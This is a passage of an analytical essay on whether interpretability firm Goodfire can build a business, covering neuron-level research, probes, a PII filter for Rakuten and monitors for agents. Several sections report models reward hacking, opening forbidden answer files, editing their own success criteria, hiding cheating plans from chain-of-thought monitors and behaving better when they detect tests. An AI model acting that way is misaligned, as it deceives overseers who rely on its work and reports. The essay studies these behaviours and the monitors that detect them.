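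On November 10 Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they examined. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. When it used the description to imitate a neuron that had been removed, it repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

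Telling a passage from random text is a fairly easy test, because even a vague label like "ships" would be enough to pick out a passage about the *Titanic*. Imitating the neuron is a harder and more convincing test. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an outside group using the pseudonym inneratom-ai (2026) later reran the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons. The group also noted that Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, Goodfire's model kept about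 18 per cent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 per cent.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about size applies here too. Even if all 286,000 neurons had perfectly clear labels, nobody could read them all to find out why the model chose one word. A person or an AI agent would have to summarise them, and the summary could again leave out the rare case that mattered.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, got results more favourable to Cammarata. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines both what makes a neuron respond and what it adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B seemed to respond to both password cracking and the Bible. In both settings it added the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of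 the fourth Gospel. Supplying that word is a single function, but the neuron would have two functions if its role were to recognise the person or thing named. The 1 per cent figure also does not cover neurons that add different concepts on different occasions.

None of these checks tests the 90 per cent figure itself, which inneratom-ai plans to test next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides more useful evidence for customers. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but needed no training or labels. So the science looks stronger than it did when Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, and it may be good enough for some products, though not for guarantees.

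### What rivals can copy

All those checks used methods or models that were open to anyone. The inneratom-ai group published its results 18 days after Goodfire's paper. A sceptic will ask why outsiders who can rerun a company's research that quickly couldn't also sell it.

Goodfire has made its work easier to copy by publishing it. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes how the company trained an SAE for one of Meta's models, including which collection of chatbot conversations gave the best features, so a rival can skip the trials that failed. Goodfire later gave away the SAEs behind Ember and put an atlas of neurons online. Neuronpedia, a public website, offers a good part of what Ember charged for. People can use it to look up features from open-source SAEs, steer models with them, trace circuits and export the data.

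Cammarata's discovery could make things worse for his employer. Training a good SAE takes money and skill, which keeps some competitors out, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model already has its neurons, though someone still has to describe them. By inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. If an agent could describe each one for a hypothetical ten cents, describing them all would cost about $130,000, and a single laboratory could pay for the work and publish the results for everyone.

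Agents are already doing this kind of work. Goodfire was using them for its own research by mid-2025, and Shone and Dunlap used one based on Anthropic's Claude to choose neurons. In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, discusses a machine-learning research agent at $1,000 a month. Ten of them would cost $120,000 a year, probably less than one experienced researcher. Someone would still need to pick sensible experiments and catch bad results, but a small team could attempt far more than before. Anthropic and OpenAI, both potential customers of Goodfire, also make the models that the best agents run on, so they can get this labour at cost.

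### What a company could keep

A business can be profitable even if its methods are free. Anyone can copy Linux, yet Red Hat earned billions by packaging and supporting it, and IBM bought the company for $34 billion in 2019. An interpretability company would likewise need to offer something that customers couldn't easily get from the published work.

Infrastructure is the most obvious candidate for an advantage that is hard to copy. Reading activations from a model with a trillion parameters, storing them and running thousands of experiments on them is hard engineering, and Goodfire has worked with models of that size. Balsam expects researchers to use different tools for different parts of a model rather than settle on a single method. If he is right, a platform that makes those tools work together would be harder to copy than any one paper. But frontier developers already have infrastructure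 for their own models, so this advantage is worth more with smaller customers.

Customer data could be a stronger barrier. A company that has repaired fifty chatbots knows which faults are common and which repairs fail, and none of that appears in the literature. But the customers own their models and messages. A bank might refuse to let Goodfire reuse what it learned from the bank's data, and an AI developer would almost certainly refuse if the next client were a rival. Goodfire could still carry over general lessons about what works, which is roughly how consultants build their expertise.

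The scarcity of researchers could also make a company harder to copy. If Ho's guess of 150 researchers was about right, hiring even twenty of them would have left noticeably fewer for everyone else. But researchers can leave. It is also too early to tell whether agents will make researchers less scarce or make the best ones more valuable by letting each of them direct more work.

Goodfire could also publish less. A secret method might give it a lead of months or years, but researchers often want to publish, and customers would have to trust results that no outsider had checked. Cammarata's essay brought Goodfire more attention than an advertisement would have, because everyone could read it and argue about it. The best compromise is probably to publish the science and keep secret the details of making it work on a particular customer's model.

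### No business, a small business or a company to buy

The harshest conclusion, that there is no business in interpretability, looks too strong. It holds only if customers can get equally good results from simpler methods or do the interpretability themselves at little cost. Some surely will, but OpenAI made an agreement with Goodfire even though it has its own researchers and the means to copy published work.

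A sceptic could more plausibly expect a good small business. A firm that completed twenty contracts a year at $1 million each and spent $15 million on staff and computing would make $5 million a year. A buyer paying twenty times its profit would value it at $100 million. Founders who owned most of the firm would be delighted, but if Goodfire were worth that much, its Series B investors, who bought in at a $1.25 billion valuation, would lose more than nine-tenths of their money.

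An interpretability company may instead be worth most to an acquirer. Easy copying hurts a company that sells a method to many customers, because competitors push down the price. It matters much less to a frontier developer that uses the method to improve its own models, since the developer profits by selling the models. A developer might therefore pay more for Goodfire's staff and know-how than Goodfire could earn from them on its own. The reported proposal of more than $5 billion is consistent with this explanation. At that price, the Series B investors would have made about four times their money within a year, whether or not Goodfire ever built a large business.

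A venture-scale return from selling the company depends on very few bidders. If an AI developer bought it, the company would also lose its other large customers, since developers would be unlikely to let a rival's subsidiary inspect their models.

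## Whether frontier developers will buy from outside

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, have the largest AI budgets and the most to lose when a model misbehaves. When Goodfire announced its Series B in February 2026, two of its employees suggested that such companies needed its help, in the Latent Space podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. The host recalled a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users absurdly, and asked whether OpenAI would have avoided this by working with Goodfire. "I think so," said Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product. OpenAI had solved the problem itself, without interpretability, by withdrawing the update.

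Soon after the announcement, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, gave a much less hopeful view of these companies as buyers.

### "Terrible customers"

McGrath was answering questions for Goodfire in an online discussion of the funding round, where he called the company's essay on intentional design, which he wrote, "my doc". He had promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that makes itself far more capable than people. Another commenter pointed out that the leading AI companies openly plan to build this within two or three years, and asked whether the promise ruled them out and whether McGrath didn't expect them to be among Goodfire's main customers.

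He thought it "highly unlikely" that they would be. From a purely commercial point of view, he wrote, they are "terrible customers".

McGrath expects any frontier developer to want exclusivity. A technique that makes a model invent fewer facts is worth more to OpenAI if Anthropic and Google can't have it, so selling to one developer would mean giving up sales to the rest. He describes the market as close to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, and concludes that a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. If four developers would each pay $10 million a year for the technique, an exclusive contract would have to bring in more than $40 million a year. Goodfire's contracts with large companies are worth seven figures, according to Cognitive Revolution, so the exclusive contract would have to be at least four times as big as any of them.

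A bill that large gives the developer a reason to do the work itself. For $40 million a year it could employ twenty researchers at $2 million each, and the work is close to what its staff already do well.

A developer could also learn Goodfire's methods by using them. McGrath expects the best techniques to require major changes to a developer's training software, and his Goodfire essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, shows why. In his example, a model learns from texts in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. At each step, training computes a *gradient*, which shows how small changes to the parameters would bring the model's output closer to the text. Ordinary training applies the whole gradient, so the model gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. McGrath's team uses an SAE to see which features the gradient would strengthen, with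 the aim of keeping the improvement in arithmetic and discarding the pirate talk.

Deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because the model learns the same habit another way. McGrath says other algorithms succeed. Whichever one Goodfire uses would have to run throughout training, inside the developer's software and with access to its model and data. The developer's engineers would need to understand the code to fix it when an expensive training run goes wrong, and they would then have little need for Goodfire to explain it. The essay also names four earlier techniques that inspired the work, including gradient routing, so a capable team would already know where to start.

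The other commenter doubted that selling to developers had to be so intrusive. They had imagined a simpler product for *post-training*, the stage in which a developer shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model produces answers and receives a score for each. A probe could supply part of the score by detecting unwanted behaviour in the activations.

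Goodfire's own work on hallucinations, false statements that models make up, supports this objection. The researchers trained a probe to detect hallucinations and ran it on a copy of the model that training did not change. They used the probe's readings as rewards for the model being trained. According to McGrath, the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the finished model. A developer could add such a reward without rebuilding much of its training software.

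A product that is easy to install can also be easy to keep using without the vendor. A simple probe for Llama 3.3 70B consists of 8,192 weights and a bias, which fit in a file smaller than most photographs. A developer with that file has the whole probe. Goodfire would still know how it chose the training examples and which earlier probes had failed. The developer would need that knowledge for its next model, so it would have a reason to hire Goodfire again, though perhaps only once or twice.

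### The sales McGrath would still make

McGrath refused to promise that Goodfire would never sell to leading developers. He thought it might sell them tools for monitoring deployed models, which he considered almost certainly harmless, and said Goodfire had some good probes. He could also imagine selling techniques that help with alignment and make a model only slightly more capable, such as ways to reduce hallucinations or adjust behaviour in response to written feedback.

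These exceptions concern what would be safe to sell, and monitoring avoids only some of his commercial objections. A developer has less reason to demand exclusive use of a probe that detects requests for help with a biological weapon, since a disaster involving a rival's model could lead to regulation of the whole industry. Monitoring also doesn't change the training software. But probes are among the easiest interpretability tools for developers to build, and developers are already building them.

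McGrath would endorse using the more powerful training methods in a potentially risky frontier training run only if researchers could still check the result independently, because a model trained to satisfy an interpretability tool might pass that tool's test without being safe. He also admitted that even a method that met every condition would be worthless unless developers used it when it mattered, and that he had not yet worked out how that would happen.

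So his mission might require reaching the frontier developers, but his commercial argument was that they would bring in little money. This puzzled the other commenter, because all the money seemed to be in frontier training and Goodfire's investors must have had some route to profit in mind. The commenter asked whether they expected large numbers of smaller, specialised models. McGrath's only answer on profits, elsewhere in the discussion, was that training with interpretability was one of several directions and not crucial to profits.

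### Closed weights

Outsiders can't build a tool for a frontier model on their own and then offer it to the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters, or *weights*, of their best models secret, because anyone who obtained them could run the models without paying and train away their refusals. Goodfire can't fit a probe or an SAE without the weights or a host willing to share the activations.

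It therefore demonstrates its methods on large open models. In the Latent Space interview, Goodfire engineer and researcher Mark Bissell steered Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, as it ran. He made it use Gen-Z slang without breaking its ability to use other software. The same month, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model.

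By August, Goodfire had also tried a method called predictive data debugging on the newer Kimi K3 and on a large model in the GLM family. Before training on a set of examples, its researchers run them through a model and look for active concepts that they never meant to teach. They can then find and remove the examples responsible. The host of Cognitive Revolution objected that no open model had been through reinforcement learning as intensive as frontier models had. Goodfire's Dan Balsam replied that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed considerably.

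Such a demonstration might persuade a developer, but the developer couldn't use the results directly. A probe fitted to Kimi K3 wouldn't work on Claude, because the two models arrange their concepts differently and may not have activation lists of the same length. Someone would have to fit a new probe inside Anthropic, and probably check or refit it when Anthropic trained the next model. This would be regular work for a supplier with permanent access, but any other supplier would have to wait to be let in each time, while Anthropic's own researchers could start before training had finished.

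A supplier can work on a model without taking its weights away, either by sending staff to the developer or by having the developer run the supplier's software on its own machines. Customers of Silico, Goodfire's current platform, can already bring their own computing cluster. In May 2026 Goodfire announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, for which an outside auditor examines how a company has protected customers' data over a period of months. Large companies commonly ask their software suppliers for this certification, but a developer would surely want far more before giving outsiders access to its weights.

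Another drawback for this market is that Silico's research agents run only on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google might not want either company's model to read the results of experiments on Gemini.

### What the developers do for themselves

Balsam said in August that guardrails based on probes were already standard practice at frontier developers. Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect misuse. Anthropic has developed a two-stage system for Claude, in which a probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that takes more compute. Because probes take little compute to run, they suit companies with enormous traffic. These companies can also afford to employ people to build them, and the cost of a good probe is tiny when spread over billions of messages.

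Anthropic's researchers also examine models before release. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in 2025, describes how they found internal representations of the idea that a situation was a test. When they suppressed these representations, the model behaved worse in some of the tests, so part of its good behaviour apparently depended on them. A developer would want to know this before release, but an outside company could have done the work only if Anthropic had given it access to an unreleased model. Anthropic has also continued its own research since investing in Goodfire in 2025. In July 2026 it published a paper on verbalizable representations, the parts of a model's internal state that the model can put into words.

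OpenAI may need more help. A developer can often tell what a model is doing just by having another language model read its *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before answering. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. One researcher, working in a personal capacity, estimated that Astra could do 7.2 successive steps of arithmetic without writing anything down, compared with 4.1 for the next best model. If a model can work out more without writing it down, its chain of thought may leave out more of what matters, which would make reading its activations more useful.

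This makes interpretability more valuable to OpenAI without making an outside supplier necessary. Any tool that reads Astra's activations has to run where OpenAI keeps the weights, and OpenAI's own researchers already work there. OpenAI could also try to train the next model to write its reasoning more clearly. Goodfire gains if OpenAI has more urgent questions than its own researchers can answer, and that seems to have been true even before September. The talks with Goodfire that The Information reported began over the summer, after the security breaches, so the report on Astra can't have started them, though it may have helped them progress.

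### Buying the company instead

The commenter who questioned McGrath expected a developer to try Goodfire's products or form a partnership, and then to buy the company. The commenter wrote that building a machine-learning business to sell to a frontier developer had worked pretty well for others. An acquisition would also avoid most of McGrath's problems. The buyer would get exclusivity automatically and would have no reason to cut out a supplier it owned, and Goodfire would no longer need to hide its methods from its customer.

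The developers certainly buy companies. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Eyes $6B Decart Deal* (2026) lists recent examples:

| Buyer | Company | Date | What the company makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | io | May 2025 | Consumer devices |
| Anthropic | Bun | December 2025 | Tools for running and developing JavaScript programs |
| Anthropic | Vercept | February 2026 | AI that operates a computer |
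| OpenAI | Promptfoo | March 2026 | Security and testing software for AI |
| OpenAI | Astral | March 2026 | Tools for Python programmers |
| Anthropic | Stainless | May 2026 | Tools for connecting software to AI models |

None of these is an interpretability company. Promptfoo is the closest, since its customers also want to find out what is wrong with an AI system, but its software tests the system from the outside, by sending inputs and checking the outputs. OpenAI's agreement to buy it suggests that a developer may prefer to own this sort of tool rather than pay to use it. Anthropic has mostly bought small technical teams. An interpretability startup would fit that pattern, but Anthropic already has one of the best interpretability teams in the world.

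OpenAI's reported proposal of more than $5 billion for Goodfire was far larger than the small purchases. It was closer in size to OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase of io and the deal of about $6 billion that Anthropic was reportedly discussing for Decart, whose software gets more work out of AI chips. Decart's value to Anthropic is fairly easy to estimate. If a developer spends $20 billion a year on computing, software that saves 5 per cent is worth $1 billion a year. Goodfire would find it much harder to estimate the value of preventing a breach or finding a fault in time. Still, someone at OpenAI was apparently willing to name a price, and recent breaches would have made the possible losses easier to imagine.

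The commenter's prediction came close to being true within nine months, but no frontier developer is yet known to have bought an interpretability company.

### The contracts so far

The talks covered "a possible acquisition or partnership", according to The Information, and ended in November's agreement to place Goodfire's researchers inside OpenAI. The agreement appears to be the only publicly known contract under which a frontier developer brings in an interpretability company to study its models. Its price has not been disclosed.

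Microsoft, which trains its own models and also sells access to other companies' models, may be another case. But Goodfire says only that it partnered with Microsoft "to deploy our technology". That could mean work on Microsoft's own models, on models it hosts for customers or on something else, and the statement gives no information about revenue. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has announced a contract with an interpretability company.

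The OpenAI agreement shows that McGrath was too pessimistic about whether a leading developer would hire Goodfire, though his reasons hold up better than his forecast. Goodfire gets around the secrecy of the weights by sending researchers into OpenAI, but OpenAI's staff will see how they work and could carry on without them. It is also unclear whether OpenAI got any exclusivity, though Goodfire's managers reportedly hoped to serve several developers and so had reason to resist it.

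Serving several developers will be awkward even if every contract allows it. A researcher who has spent six months looking inside Astra can't forget what they learned when they start work at Google. Law firms and consultancies handle such conflicts by keeping separate teams for rival clients, but Goodfire had only a little over 40 employees in February 2026. Sending ten of them to OpenAI and ten to Google would take up about half its workforce.

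The money might not be large either. If OpenAI paid $2 million a year for each of ten researchers, Goodfire would receive $20 million a year, and much of that would go to their salaries. This could be a good deal for a small company, especially if the researchers came back knowing what goes wrong in the most advanced models. To earn much more from frontier developers without selling itself, Goodfire would need them to keep paying for software after its researchers had left. McGrath's argument gives the developers good reasons to build that software themselves.

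## Whether companies that run their own models will pay

Goodfire doesn't need a frontier developer's permission to work on a model whose weights its customer already holds. Some companies train their own models or adapt open ones to their business. Others are *hosts*, which run open-weight models on their own chips and sell access by the token. In October 2026, ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers of Kimi K3. Because they offer the same model, they compete mainly on price and speed, and a good safety monitor would give one of them something different to sell.

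Hosts also have a reason to want a monitor. When the British and American governments' AI testing institutes evaluated Kimi K3, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks, according to NIST, the US standards agency. A host that wants protection therefore has to add its own. But hosts can already search messages for forbidden phrases, train a small text classifier, or have a second language model check the first. Interpretability tools would have to work better than these methods by enough to be worth paying for.

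### What makes a probe cheap

The shop's chatbot computes activations for every token of Maria's message whether or not anyone looks at them. In Llama 3.3 70B this takes roughly 70 billion multiplications per token, about one for each parameter. A simple probe on one layer adds 8,192 more, an increase of about one part in 8.5 million.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades or checks another model's inputs or outputs. It can't reuse the chatbot's activations, so it has to process the whole text again. Even a small judge with 8 billion parameters would add about 11 per cent to the computation, and a judge as large as the chatbot would roughly double it. Users also have to wait if the shop wants the judge to finish before they see the answer. A probe can check each token as the chatbot produces it, with what Latent Space calls "near-zero latency".

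Adding probes to the serving software is harder than doing the arithmetic they require. Hosts tune this software to produce tokens as fast as possible, and copying out activations can slow it down. A model with a trillion parameters also needs several chips, which split the work of each layer. Goodfire's engineers avoided some difficult changes to the serving software by collecting activations at points where the chips already have to combine their results. Once a host has done this work, it can run a hundred probes on the same activations for little more than the cost of one, but a host that wants only one probe may not think the work worthwhile.

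### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten, one of Ember's early users, had almost the same problem as the shop. It wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and emails from messages to its AI agent before sending them to outside model providers. Goodfire and Rakuten reported their solution in October 2025 in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*.

For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't train on real customers' data, so they used a language model to write examples in English and Japanese. They ran the examples through Llama 3.1 8B, which served as a *sidecar*, a small model that works alongside the one answering customers. They trained some probes on the sidecar's raw activations and others on the features of an SAE. Each probe labeled every token as part of a name, address, phone number or email, or as none of these. For comparison, they also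 *fine-tuned* DeBERTa, an older and much smaller text model, by training it further on this one task. They then tested the probes and DeBERTa on real messages.

The researchers cared most about *recall*, the share of the personal data that a filter finds, because anything it misses leaks out. The SAE probes held up much better than the raw-activation probes when the researchers moved from invented messages to real ones. The SAE probes tied with DeBERTa when a filter had to mark exactly the right tokens, but did worse than DeBERTa when marking half of an address or phone number was enough.

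The SAE probe compared better with LLM judges. It scored 96 per cent on F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The same Llama model scored 51 per cent when prompted to pick out the personal data, so its activations contained a good deal of information that prompting did not bring out. Larger judges could match the probe, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much to run and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much. A sensible customer would use the cheaper judge, so the tenfold difference is the relevant one. Goodfire's marketing version, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, puts it at 15 times. The published cost comparison leaves out DeBERTa, which is smaller than the sidecar and would probably cost less to run.

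The sidecar expands the potential market to companies that use closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic, because it reads the customer's message, not the activations of the model that answers. But these companies lose the probe's biggest saving, since they have to run an extra model with 8 billion parameters just to get activations. Those activations also contain no information about what the answering model is going to do. The probe is then a text classifier that works from another model's activations, and it has to compete with ordinary text classifiers.

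For a shop that wants one filter, fine-tuning DeBERTa looks like the better choice. Goodfire concedes that probes are the wrong tool in some contexts, and its argument for them depends on the customer wanting more filters later. If the shop later decides to catch medical details or threats, it can add a probe to the sidecar it already runs, without any risk of making the phone-number filter worse. With DeBERTa, it would have to retrain the classifier and test it again on phone numbers, or run a second classifier. A bank with forty rules might save a lot by using probes.

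Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, and Goodfire describes the deployment as the first known use of SAEs by a company to guard a language model. So at least one large company with an adequate alternative chose the interpretability tool, though Goodfire doesn't mention a price in its accounts of the project.

### Plain probes and sparse autoencoders

Goodfire's researchers were surprised that the SAE had helped, since most comparisons in 2025 had found that SAEs did not. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that probes on SAE features did not usually beat probes on raw activations. In the tests that led Google DeepMind's team to give SAEs lower priority, SAE probes did worse than raw-activation probes on kinds of messages that they had not seen in training.

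AxBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers published in early 2025, tested detection and steering. SAEs were worse at detecting concepts than a simple method much like Wisent's, which uses the difference between average activations on examples with and without a concept. Telling the model what to do in the prompt steered it better than altering its activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* introduces linear probes as "the dumbest possible technique" and says that attempts to do useful work with maps of features generally failed to beat simpler methods.

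Rakuten's data may explain why its result was different. The invented messages differed greatly from the real ones, and many messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. On English alone, the plain probes did better. Tilde's team had earlier reported another success for SAEs with Sieve, also on a task with little data. So an SAE may be worth its cost to a customer with few or poor training examples, but probably not to one with many good ones.

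A company selling these tools would prefer the SAE to outperform plain probes, which customers can build much more easily themselves. If plain probes are usually enough, the seller can charge mainly for finding the right examples, testing the probe on realistic cases and getting it to run inside the customer's software. Goodfire seems to have accepted this, since its next important monitor started from a difference between two averages.

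### The monitor sold through Baseten

In October 2026 Goodfire began selling monitors for AI agents through Baseten, a host of open models. Baseten says it has raised more than $2 billion at a valuation of $13 billion. It sells Kimi K3 and other models through Microsoft's cloud, where they appear on the customer's existing Microsoft bill. A host like this could be very useful to Goodfire because the host's customers already run their models where a monitor can read the activations, so they could switch one on without installing anything.

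Goodfire published the research behind the monitors in September, in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by finding the answer key. The researchers gave three sets of agent tasks to Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and counted reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of the attempts. Their definition is broad and includes copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem from scratch.

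They then computed the difference in average activations on simple invented coding examples, which gave them a direction that was strongly present during reward hacking. To check that it wasn't just a quirk of the examples, they looked for web text that activated it. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an AI that hid information in images to cheat. Their probes also caught some cases that an LLM judge missed in the models' chains of thought.

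Press accounts of the Baseten monitor give two sets of figures. In one, it catches 94 per cent of bad sessions with 8.7 per cent false alarms, and costs $51 for 1,500 sessions, compared with $233 for an LLM judge. In the other, it catches 93 per cent with 5.5 per cent false alarms, and costs $185 per million exchanges.

These figures may not contradict each other. The first price works out to 3.4 cents per session, and a session is a whole job, in which an agent might exchange hundreds of messages with the software around it. At the second price, 3.4 cents would cover about 184 exchanges, a plausible number for a long programming job. The two pairs of percentages could come from the same monitor at different thresholds, since raising the threshold reduces both the false alarms and the share of bad sessions caught. They could equally come from different tests.

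The judge costs about 4.6 times as much as the probe, a far smaller difference than I would expect when a probe needs only a few thousand multiplications. The probe's $51 presumably also covers other work, perhaps running a model to get the activations or checking some sessions a second time.

### What happens to the false alarms

Even with a false-alarm rate of 5.5 per cent, most of the monitor's flags can be wrong if bad sessions are rare. If a company runs a million agent sessions and 1,000 of them are bad, the monitor flags 930 of the bad ones and 5.5 per cent of the other 999,000, or about 54,900. Fewer than 2 per cent of its flags are correct.

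That result depends heavily on how common bad sessions are:

| Bad sessions per million | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 930 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,300 | 54,450 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 93,000 | 49,500 | 65% |
| 500,000 | 465,000 | 27,500 | 94% |

The calculation assumes that the rates apply to whole sessions. If the 5.5 per cent rate instead applies to each exchange, and the errors are independent, about two-thirds of innocent sessions with 20 exchanges would set off at least one alarm.

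In the first row, a person or an automated system has to review almost 56,000 flagged sessions. At five minutes each, human review would take about 4,700 hours, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person. A second stage would have to remove more than 98 per cent of the false flags, while keeping every real one, for even half of the remaining flags to be real.

An LLM judge is the obvious second stage. At the reported $233 for 1,500 sessions, checking the flagged ones would cost about $8,700. With $34,000 for the monitor, the total is about $43,000, compared with $155,000 for using the judge on everything. Suppose the judge confirms 95 per cent of the real flags and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the false ones. That leaves about 3,600 sessions for people to read, roughly a quarter of them actually bad. Reading them would take one person two months. The two stages together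 miss 116 of the original 1,000 bad sessions. The real number would probably be higher, since sessions that are hard for the monitor to classify may well be hard for the judge too.

Google's researchers reached a similar design for catching requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that combining probes with prompted classifiers (language models given written instructions about what to flag) gives the best accuracy at a low cost.

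In this arrangement, a probe is worth what it saves on judging, and those savings could shrink. If the price of an equally good judge fell by 80 per cent, the company could judge all one million sessions for $31,000, less than it now pays for the monitor alone. Goodfire would then have to cut its price or catch things the judge can't.

Privacy makes the second stage harder too. On Microsoft's platform, Baseten stores no prompts or responses, which is part of the appeal for companies with confidential data. A probe can work under that rule because it reads the activations without saving the session. But a person can't review a session that wasn't saved, so the customer would have to let the system save flagged sessions, 98 per cent of which are innocent.

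The monitor looks much more useful to companies that train agents. If half of the attempts in a training run involve cheating, as in Goodfire's experiments, nearly every flag is real and nobody needs to read them all. Engineers can look for tasks with many flags and fix the ones that are impossible or easy to cheat on. Far fewer companies train agents than use them, but cheating is a more expensive problem for the companies that train them.

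### Monitors that need no activations

Goodfire is entering a crowded market. According to Inc. Russia, the startup accelerator Y Combinator has funded 106 companies connected with monitoring AI agents, and three other startups in the field, Braintrust, LangChain and Judgment Labs, have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Apollo Research, which tried Ember early on, launched its own monitor, Watcher, in February 2026. Watcher examines what a coding agent is about to do and can block the action or ask a person to approve it. It works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which run on models whose activations customers can't read.

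Simple classifiers can also do part of the job. In *Models watching models*, Olickel (2026) ran one called Jev on 220,297 tool calls, which are an agent's requests to take actions such as running a command or editing a file. It flagged 3,814, or 1.73 per cent, including cases where an agent had edited the criteria for its own success. He found it useful but wouldn't trust it to keep agents secure. According to Inc. Russia, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison would rather rely on detailed records of network traffic than on any AI monitor.

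Goodfire's best answer is that activations are harder to fake than words. An agent that means to cheat can leave the plan out of its chain of thought, but it still has to compute the plan somewhere, so reading activations can catch deliberate deception that text-based monitors can miss. It is disputed whether activations will stay harder to fake once developers train models on what the probes find. Agents also cause plenty of trouble without deceiving anyone, and some of it can be prevented without reading activations. If an agent might delete the wrong folder by mistake, the company can just refuse it permission to delete folders.

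### Training a model to make up less

Probes can also help to change a model. In its best-known example, Goodfire used them to help roughly halve hallucinations in a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which is small enough for many companies to run themselves.

When the researchers' probe flagged a claim as probably false, the model could correct or withdraw it, which they call an *intervention*. Probes reading the unchanged copy of the model then scored each intervention for reinforcement learning, a job normally done by an LLM judge that checks the facts. An intervention earned a higher reward if the probes rated the resulting text as more truthful.

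Goodfire says that this cut hallucinations by 58 per cent without harming the model's results on standard benchmarks. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* describes the method as a proof of concept. The researchers also used the probe while the finished model was running, so the 58 per cent reduction came from the model and the probe together. A customer who installed only the retrained model should expect a smaller improvement. If the original model made 100 false claims in a batch of legal research, the improved system would still make about 42, so a lawyer would still have to check every citation.

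Goodfire also says its approach cost about 90 times less per intervention than an LLM judge. That figure covers only the scoring, not the whole training run. If a run had a million interventions and a judge cost one cent for each, scoring would cost $10,000 with the judge and about $111 with the probe. If everything else in the run cost $50,000, the total would fall from $60,000 to about $50,100, a saving of about one-sixth. Cheap scoring becomes more valuable if it lets the company train on many more examples than it could afford to score with a judge.

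The model might learn to satisfy the probe instead of telling the truth. Goodfire's team did not see this happen. When they trained harder, the model became incoherent before it learned to fool the probe, according to Rosa Del Mar's *Probe Based Hallucination Reduction And Monitorability Constraints* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview. That is reassuring about this model and this amount of training, but a more capable model might fool the probe while still writing coherently. A customer would also want to see the method compared with letting the model look up its facts, which many companies already do.

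In November 2026 Goodfire published a follow-up on cheating. According to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, the researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. With ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. The researchers sharply reduced the cheating by penalising the models when a probe detected it. The models were only about 1/300th the size of frontier systems, which is a serious limitation for OpenAI but matters less to a company that runs small open models. If a frontier model has 3 trillion parameters, 1/300th of that is 10 billion, slightly more than Rakuten's sidecar.

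Another of Goodfire's results might be easier to sell because customers would see the savings on their bills. Models often keep writing out their reasoning after settling on an answer. Goodfire says a probe can detect this and stop them, saving up to 68 per cent of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. The lowest price ModelIndex.ai listed for Kimi K3's output was $9 per million tokens. At that price, a company that generated 100 billion tokens of reasoning a year would spend $900,000, and saving even 30 per cent would be worth $270,000. A host that charges by the token might be less interested, since its customers would buy fewer tokens. Many models also let users choose how much reasoning they want, which is free to try.

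### Silico

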